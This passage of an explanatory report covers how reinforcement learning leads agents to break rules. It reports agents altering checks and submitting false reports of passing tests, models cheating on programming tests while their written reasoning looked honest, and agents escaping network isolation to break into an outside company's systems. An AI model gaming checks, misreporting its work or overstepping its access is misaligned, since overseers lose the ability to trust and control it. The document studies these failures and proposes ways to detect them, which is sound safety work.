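Shen then varied the share of training tasks with the small allowance. Using fewer of these tasks delayed profitable violations but did not prevent them, so a developer who stopped training early might wrongly conclude that the change had mostly solved the problem. After equal amounts of training, the model trained only on small-allowance tasks committed profitable violations in 81.3% of its test attempts, compared with 18.8% for the model trained on a mixture containing 25% of them. Further training on the mixture raised that rate to 97.9% after 128 updates, slightly above the 95.8% that training only on small-allowance tasks produced at its last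 checkpoint.

The 97.9% applies to test tasks with the small allowance. If only a quarter of an agent's tasks had the small allowance, about a quarter of all its attempts would contain a profitable violation. Between the two stages, profitable violations increased fivefold, while the ordinary performance figure, work on tasks with the large allowance, rose only from 0.999 to 1.000.

### Work done and work reported

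In the call-limit tasks, the extra reward came from extra work. Shen also built tasks where the agent repairs software and publishes a report showing that the software passed its checks. The reward depends on the report, and the agent can change the checks or submit an old report that no longer applies to the software.

In these tasks, training on the reward increased violations from 1 in 48 attempts to all 48. The reported score approached its maximum, while the share of repair work actually done fell from 92.6% to 20.8%, even with wider permissions. A version trained with a penalty did 80.8% of the work under the strict rules, with no violations in 48 attempts.

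An evaluator needs a different check for each case. Running the original tests on the software immediately exposes a false report. The output of the agent that exceeded its call limit would have passed that kind of check because it was real, and the violations appeared only in the record of the agent's calls.

### Adding a penalty early or late

Training in Shen's experiments subtracted 1 from the reward of any attempt that contained a violation. In theory, that is enough to deter violations if breaking the rule gains less than 1. The model had no examples of compliant behaviour to copy. Under the small allowance, the trained model did slightly more work than the starting model, and it made good use of the larger allowance when given it.

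The 8.3% violation rate comes from 4 violations in 48 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the true rate could be from about 3% to 20%, and the range is probably wider because each task appears twice. This agent would fail a test that allowed violations in at most 2% of attempts.

The penalty worked less well on a model that had already learned to exceed its limits. When Shen trained such a model further, it broke the limit in 92% of attempts after training without the penalty and in 71% after training with it. The 8.3% in the table comes from a different training run, so it is only roughly comparable. Still, these results are a reason to look for violations early, while the behaviour is easier to remove.

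The experiments used one small model and tasks that Shen had built to contain a violation that would raise reward. Each comparison used one trained model per method, so another training run might give different rates. Shen suggests that larger models may start out safer but could also learn less obvious violations, though he lacked the computing power to test this. The results show that reward training can produce such violations despite clear rules, but not how often ordinary training tasks contain similar conflicts.

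### Evidence from larger language models

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models that learned to exploit flaws in the company's training tasks also behaved badly in unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with public models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. The models were rewarded for solving programming problems, as judged by tests, but they could also pass the tests by using three tricks, such as ending the program before the tests ran.

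In one version, the instructions described the tricks and told the models not to use them. All four models learned to use them anyway under most training settings. In another version, the researchers first trained the models on invented articles about the tricks, and the instructions didn't mention the tricks. Two of the four models then learned to use them. Violations do not always keep increasing, since one model in the first version learned to use the tricks but later stopped.

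Learning to cheat on programming tests had an inconsistent effect on other behaviour. In the Frame Colleague test, two runs of the same 7-billion-parameter model misbehaved in 65% and 39% of cases. The largest model showed little increase in misbehaviour in the first version, and a combination of the two versions reduced it. Learning to cheat therefore does not reliably predict other violations, and an evaluator has to measure each kind separately.

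*Countdown-Code* (2026) compares models before and after reinforcement learning on a number puzzle with a similar loophole. On separate programming problems, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's cheating rate rose from 4% at the start of training to 41% at the end. Qwen3-8B's rate rose from 3% after an intermediate stage of learning from examples to 17% after reinforcement learning. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was made by applying reinforcement learning to a version of DeepSeek-V3, cheated substantially more often than DeepSeek-V3 on the same tasks.

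Violation rates can differ as much between successive commercial models as between successive checkpoints. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) compares Anthropic models on 49 software tasks that all of them had passed according to the automatic score, so the score could not distinguish them. Claude Opus 4.7 had a violation on 12 of the tasks and the later Claude Fable 5 on 36. The rate then fell with Claude Fable 5.1, so newer models are not always worse. Releases differ in much more than the amount of reinforcement learning, and some of the test setups may have made cheating easier than others.

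*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, measured how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The researchers made two copies of each checkpoint from a single training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards a certain programming style and the user or the company prefers the opposite. They trained the other copy on documents with the two preferences reversed. If the first copy used the style in 70% of its programs and the second in 20%, the gap would be 50 percentage points towards the grader's preference.

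The gap tended to grow from the early to the late checkpoints. It stayed near zero when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as the user and the company. In a further test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed for the task. What the model had learned about the grader from the documents strongly affected whether the late checkpoint kept its promise, but had much less effect on the early checkpoint's behaviour.

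This study measures sensitivity to the grader rather than violations, and it covers one training run. But it suggests that a late checkpoint may comply mainly when compliance seems likely to earn a good grade. If so, the same violation rate in a safety test could be weaker evidence of safety at a late checkpoint than at an early one.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents looking for solutions to a task exploited weaknesses in their computing infrastructure, got around the network isolation meant to contain them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Shen cites OpenAI's account of the incident as an example of agents crossing a boundary to complete a task. A single incident does not show how often agents commit such violations or whether more training made them more likely.

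### Training that left safety intact

Reinforcement learning does not always make a language model less safe. Cho and colleagues studied models trained on mathematics and programming tasks whose answers a program can check. They gave each model about 1,400 harmful requests before and after training, and another model judged whether the answers were harmful. On average, the share of harmful answers fell by 3 percentage points. The share rose by 25 points for two models that had instead learned by imitating worked solutions.

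Although the average rate of harmful answers fell after training, the rate rose in some cases. On the largest set of requests, a 32-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 9.9% before training and 15.7% afterwards. Part of the average improvement comes from a mathematics model that started with a very high rate, which fell from 62.6% to 38% on the same set.

The theory in the same paper explains why the results differ from Shen's. Suppose s is 1 for safe behaviour and 0 for unsafe behaviour, and w = exp(reward/β) is the factor by which training multiplies each behaviour's probability. The change in the share of safe behaviour is then

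Cov(s, w)/E[w],

where both terms are calculated for the starting policy. If reward and safety are independent, the covariance is zero and training leaves safety unchanged. For the delivery robot, the covariance is negative because trips through the closed ward earn the most. At a factor of 10, the formula gives a fall of 14.5 percentage points in permitted trips, which matches the third row of the table.

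In a mathematics exercise, being willing to answer harmful requests does not help a model find the right number, so treating the two as independent is a reasonable approximation. In Shen's tasks, breaking the rule increases the reward by design, as unethical choices often did in the MACHIAVELLI story games. Cho and colleagues also tested a different behavior, answering harmful requests. A model could refuse all such requests and still exceed a call limit while working as an agent.

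*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) supports this explanation by comparing two kinds of training on programming tasks. The researchers started with two models they had trained to follow rules, and tested them on programming problems with contradictory requirements, where passing the tests means cheating. After ordinary training, the models cheated in 0.5% and 6.4% of cases. After training on tasks that rewarded cheating, they cheated in 52% and 13%. But ordinary training also increased lying on a separate honesty test, from about 18% in both models to 25% in one and 23% in the other, so the low cheating rates do not show that it left safety intact on other measures.

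### What to measure at each checkpoint

Testing during training is already part of some companies' plans. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes company policies that schedule evaluations before deployment, during training and after deployment, and that set conditions for halting development. Højmark and colleagues also recommend auditing checkpoints during training. The studies above suggest repeating five measurements at every checkpoint, on tasks that are not part of the training:

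1. The return, split into task reward and any safety penalty.
2. The work actually done, measured by a check that the agent cannot alter. A growing difference between this and the reported score is a sign that the reward no longer measures the work.
3. The violation rate on tasks where breaking a rule pays. In a large mixed test, a few such tasks may hardly affect the average.
4. The work done on the same tasks with wider permission, to tell obedience from a lack of skill.
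5. The violation rate on tasks where earlier checkpoints had none.

The violation rate should come from the record of the agent's actions. Golechha and colleagues found that a penalty for moving away from the starting model led some models to use the tricks while their written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. Searching that reasoning for signs of cheating would have missed these cases.

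Comparing a checkpoint's actions with those of a trusted earlier agent does not reliably detect problematic policies. Pan and colleagues tested several automatic detectors that make this comparison. On at least one task, each detector had less than a 60% chance of ranking a problematic policy above an acceptable one, compared with 50% for guessing.

A developer also has to decide in advance how many violations should pause training. Suppose the permitted rate is 2%, and each checkpoint makes 300 attempts at tasks where a violation would increase reward. If training pauses at 12 or more violations, a checkpoint with a true rate of 6% would trigger a pause about 95% of the time. A checkpoint with a true rate of 2% would trigger one only about 2% of the time, but over 20 such checkpoints the chance of at least one false alarm is almost a third. After a pause, the developer should therefore repeat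 the test with new attempts before drawing conclusions.

Developers should stop a training run if the repeated test confirms any of three patterns. The first is a rising return while the violation rate is above the permitted level. The second is a rising reported score while the agent does less work, because further training would then reward the false reports. The third is frequent violations on tasks where earlier checkpoints had none, even if the overall rate is still acceptable. If the agent commits a severe violation, such as breaking into an outside system, developers should stop the run immediately, without waiting to measure a rate.

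*SimHack* (2026) defines the onset of reward hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled attempts involve it. This definition is convenient for research, but a rule for stopping training would need to trigger much earlier. The study also found that a higher initial rate of hacking did not necessarily mean an earlier onset, so a low first measurement does not justify testing less often. Its method uses a few complete training runs to learn how hacking spreads, then predicts the onset in a new run with a median error of 11%.

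In 2026, OpenAI combined continuous monitoring with pauses. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the monitoring aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, and teams are expected to pause the activity if a critical security boundary has probably been crossed. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks, and held back its largest planned run while it trained and evaluated smaller ones. A forum post, *openai has already ended an internal pause*, objects that OpenAI had not published its standard for resuming, so outsiders could not judge whether the company had met it. The post asks companies to publish such criteria before they decide whether to resume.

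Before resuming training, a developer can return to the last checkpoint with an acceptable violation rate and change the part of the reward or the training tasks that let violations earn reward. In *SimHack*, the researchers used their predictions to choose safer sets of tasks and to find the tasks that contributed most to hacking. In new training runs, these changes to the tasks delayed hacking and improved performance on the real task.

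## Agents with high training reward in changed conditions

An agent can also become less safe without further training if its environment differs from the one it trained in. Developers measure return with particular starting states, surroundings and opponents. In a situation that never arose under those conditions, the policy still picks an action, but the agent has never received a reward or penalty for that choice.

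### Equal in training, different elsewhere

Suppose two delivery robots train in a hospital where people cross the corridor only at marked crossings. Robot A brakes for any person ahead, while Robot B brakes only for a person at a marked crossing. In this hospital both rules lead to the same actions, so both robots take 40 seconds per trip, earn a reward of 60 and touch nobody.

The robots then move to a hospital where somebody steps out of an unmarked door on one trip in five. Robot A stops for five seconds on those trips, and robot B hits the person.

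| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Return in training | 60 | 60 |
| Return in the new hospital, no penalty for contact | 59 | 60 |
| Return in the new hospital, penalty of 50 per contact | 59 | 50 |
| Violation rate in the new hospital | 0% | 20% |

A penalty for touching people doesn't change the training returns, because neither robot touches anyone during training. In the new hospital, the penalty lowers robot B's return below robot A's, but without it robot B still scores slightly higher.

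The bound based on the return gap also applies only to the conditions in which someone measured the return. If a share s of the situations in use are new, and the violation rate in familiar ones is p, the overall rate can be as high as s + (1 − s)p. With s = 5% and p = 0.1%, that is about 5.1%. More test trips in the old hospital can reduce the uncertainty about p, but not about the violation rate in the new situations.

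### Pursuing the wrong goal competently

Langosco, Koch and colleagues showed this with trained agents in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They used CoinRun, a video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how agents cope with new levels. The agent starts at the far left, dies if it hits an obstacle, and is rewarded only for collecting a coin at the far right. After training, the researchers moved the coin to a random place the agent could reach.

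The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. During training, running to the end had always earned the same reward as looking for the coin. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels. The agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent did not seek out the coin and carried on past it, so the small difference may only mean that it died or got stuck less often.

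The large number of training levels did not help because the coin was at the right-hand end of every one. When Langosco and colleagues placed it at random in just 2% of the levels, the agents learned to pursue the coin far more reliably, and more variation helped further. But a designer has to know which regularity to break, and a little variation is not always enough. In a maze task, the agent had to find cheese that was always in the top right corner. When the researchers varied the cheese's position within a region around that corner, the agent kept relying on the location until the region was quite large.

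The training algorithm uses a second network, the critic, to predict future reward. In CoinRun, the critic predicted high reward at the end of the level whether or not a coin was there, so its predictions did not reveal the failure either.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. They define it as occurring when an agent earns little reward in new conditions but behaves in a way that is more likely for an agent pursuing some goal than for a program without one. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add that the agent must still be capable of the intended task. This excludes agents that fail for lack of skill, such as one of theirs that got stuck when the researchers flipped its view upside down.

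The same agent shows why competence can make a failure worse. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the partner and kept losing reward. It did worse than an agent that did nothing or moved at random, which would usually have scored 0 or 1.

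An agent can also change the conditions itself. In another task by Shah and colleagues, an agent earns reward by chopping trees, which grow back more slowly as fewer remain. As the agent got better at chopping, its reward reached an early peak, and it soon cut down all the trees in most copies of the environment. Reward then stayed near zero for a long time before the agent learned to leave some trees standing. A developer who chose the checkpoint at the early peak would have had an agent that was about to destroy its source of reward.

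Most of these failures are not safety violations. The CoinRun agents missed a coin but still avoided obstacles, so they would have mostly met a requirement not to hit anything. The return also fell in all of these tasks once conditions changed. The experiments therefore show that a high training return did not predict behaviour under changed conditions, but they do not show return staying high while an agent does harm.

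### Go programs and unusual opponents

An opponent can deliberately create situations that never arose in training. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo learned by playing against itself. The researchers trained a second agent, the adversary, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's neural network while planning its moves.

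The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search (looking ahead). The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result. This protected version was about as strong as the original, winning 456 of 1,000 games against it, but it won all 1,000 games against the adversary. Like the two delivery robots, the two versions of KataGo performed similarly in ordinary conditions but very differently in unusual ones.

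A new adversary, trained with about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, then found another weakness. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and captures the whole ring. KataGo typically predicts a win with over 99% confidence for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the strategy from its games and, without computer help, won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online.

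KataGo's developers added positions with such rings to its training, and the existing adversary almost stopped winning. After more training, the adversary won again. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. In one, KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, the researchers built a new Go program with a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer. The table gives the win rates of adversaries that use rings, from both studies. More search makes a program stronger, so rows with different amounts of search are not directly comparable.

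| Defence | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 97% |
| None | 10 million | 72% |
| Added positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder but did not prevent them. After the nine rounds, KataGo could beat all the adversaries it had trained against, but it still lost 42% of games to the next adversary. A developer who repairs an agent and repeats only the old tests can therefore get a much too favourable result. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is a cause, because an agent that always faces an opponent like itself may explore too little.

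Losing a game of Go is only a stand-in for a safety failure, since nobody gets hurt. The comparison matters most where someone would gain by making an agent fail. Losses count fully in KataGo's reward, so its return against the adversary shows the problem immediately, but its record against ordinary opponents did not reveal it. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier case in which anyone had exploited these weaknesses.

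### New patients

Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured how agents' safety changes when conditions change. They trained agents to recommend insulin doses and meals to simulated diabetes patients, using eight algorithms designed to keep safety violations within a set limit. They trained each policy on one patient and tested it on others.

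The table shows five of the algorithms. Time in range is the share of time a patient's blood glucose stays within the recommended limits, and the risk index rises when glucose is dangerously low or high.

| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, new patients | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.5 | 6.3 |
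| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.3 | 20.0 |

The safety requirement was a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5. On average, every algorithm except PCPO met it on the training patient, but none met it on the new patients. The tests also ran for seven simulated days, compared with one in training, so the change of patient may not explain the whole decline.

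Results on the training patient were still somewhat useful for ranking the algorithms. Among the seven algorithms that had met the requirement, 19 of the 21 pairs kept their order by time in range. Only 15 pairs kept their order by risk index, and FOCOPS fell from second to fifth. An evaluator could have used the training results to choose a promising algorithm, but not to establish that it was safe for a new patient.

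Measuring return on the new patients would probably have given a warning, because Kwon and colleagues found that return rises with time in range in their simulator. They also tested a shield that predicts a patient's glucose and discourages risky recommendations. For type 2 patients with an insulin pump, the shield raised time in range under PPO-Lagrangian by 14 percentage points, to 93%. For those without a pump, the gain was only about 4 points, and glucose levels fluctuated more.

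### New traffic

In driving, return and safety can also decline together. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) tested three agents at simulated junctions without traffic lights. The agents had trained on different versions of a reward designed to reflect risk. Each cell gives the collision rate, then the mean return.

| Agent | Traffic density 0.5 | Density 0.75 | Density 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
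| 1 | 42.5% / −1.07 | 55.6% / −1.38 | 61.9% / −1.73 |
| 2 | 35.5% / 0.21 | 53.9% / −0.49 | 62.7% / −1.04 |
| 3 | 19.6% / 0.78 | 30.5% / 0.32 | 38.8% / −0.10 |

Each agent's return fell as its collisions increased, and both changed most for agent 2. A developer watching the return in denser traffic would have noticed the problem. But at the highest density, agent 2 collided about as often as agent 1, even though agent 2's return was clearly higher.

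The choice of test scenes can reverse a ranking. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* compares a self-play agent with PDM, a rule-based driver, in eight kinds of traffic. PDM scored higher in all eight when the test used 1,000 randomly chosen scenes, but the self-play agent scored higher in all eight when it used 1,000 scenes chosen for their difficult interactions. In the difficult scenes, the self-play agent scored 59.5 among copies of a self-play driver, 46.7 in rule-based traffic and 38.8 among cars that replayed recorded journeys. An agent scores zero on a scene if it causes a collision, leaves the road or misses its goal, so the scores alone do not show how much of the drop came from collisions.

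Many recorded scenes offer little chance of a collision. *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examined a large set of recordings from the company Waymo. The car under test never moves in 20% of them, and 30% start with no other road user within 10 metres. On scenes from this set, three self-play agents reached their goals in 95.6% to 99.8% of cases, with collision rates from 4.4% down to zero.

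Wu and colleagues then trained a generator to place one additional car so that a dangerous encounter was more likely. The generator set only where the car started and where it was heading, and an existing driving policy then drove it. They discarded scenes in which this car and the tested agent's car collided within the first second, because the agent would have had no time to react. Across 12 combinations of tested agent and traffic, collisions caused by the tested agent increased substantially. The increase shows that a near-perfect record on recorded scenes can depend on what those scenes contain, although the collision rates do not estimate the danger of normal driving.

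### When safety falls and return does not

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, attacked agents trained with safety constraints by changing what they observed. One attack chose the changes that would lead the agent to earn the most reward. It effectively caused unsafe behaviour and was hard to notice because the reward did not fall.

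A constrained agent gives up reward to stay safe, so a disturbance that makes it less cautious can increase its total reward. For example, if a faulty sensor makes a crowded corridor look empty, a delivery robot that normally avoids the corridor will earn a reward of 80 instead of 60 but touch somebody on one trip in ten. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) reports that an attacker can design harmful changes to a controller's observations using only recordings of it behaving safely.

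### What a tester can vary

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates changes in the starting state, the environment's response to actions, the observations and the reward. The table adapts the first three categories and adds changes in opponents.

| What changes | Example for the delivery robot | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
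| Starting states | Start in the middle of a busy ward | Failures in places the robot rarely reaches from its usual start |
| Surroundings | Wet floors, unmarked doors | Habits that worked only because of a regularity in the training building |
| Other people and machines | Visitors who do not step aside | Reliance on cooperative behaviour |
| Deliberate opponents | Someone who tries to trap the robot | Weaknesses that ordinary encounters almost never expose |
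| Observations | A dirty or misaligned camera | Unsafe actions based on a wrong picture of the corridor |

Changing the reward reveals nothing new about an agent that has stopped learning. If the penalty for hitting an obstacle falls from 10 to 1, the agent hits obstacles as often as before but loses fewer points. Returns from two sites are therefore comparable only if both use the same reward.

Testers should also combine changes. In *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), denser traffic did little harm to any driving agent's performance when the disturbances to the agents were small. With larger disturbances, one agent's success rate in the denser traffic fell from about 80% to below 10%.

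For each condition, the tester needs the return without safety penalties, the violation rate and the number of episodes. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) plots return against cost rate for robots whose environment responds in unfamiliar ways. If an agent becomes less safe but its return stays the same, its point on such a plot moves only along the cost axis.

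Counting violations can reveal a decline in safety that is hard to detect from the return, even when the reward includes a penalty for each violation. Suppose the robot makes 1,000 trips in each of two hospitals and touches somebody on 2 trips in the old one and 15 in the new one. If the hospitals were equally safe, a split this uneven would occur in only about one in 400 comparisons. With a penalty of 50 per contact, the 13 additional contacts lower the mean return by 0.65 points. If the return varies between trips with a standard deviation of 10, the difference between the two means has a 95% margin of error of about 0.9 points, so the tester could easily attribute the lower return to chance.
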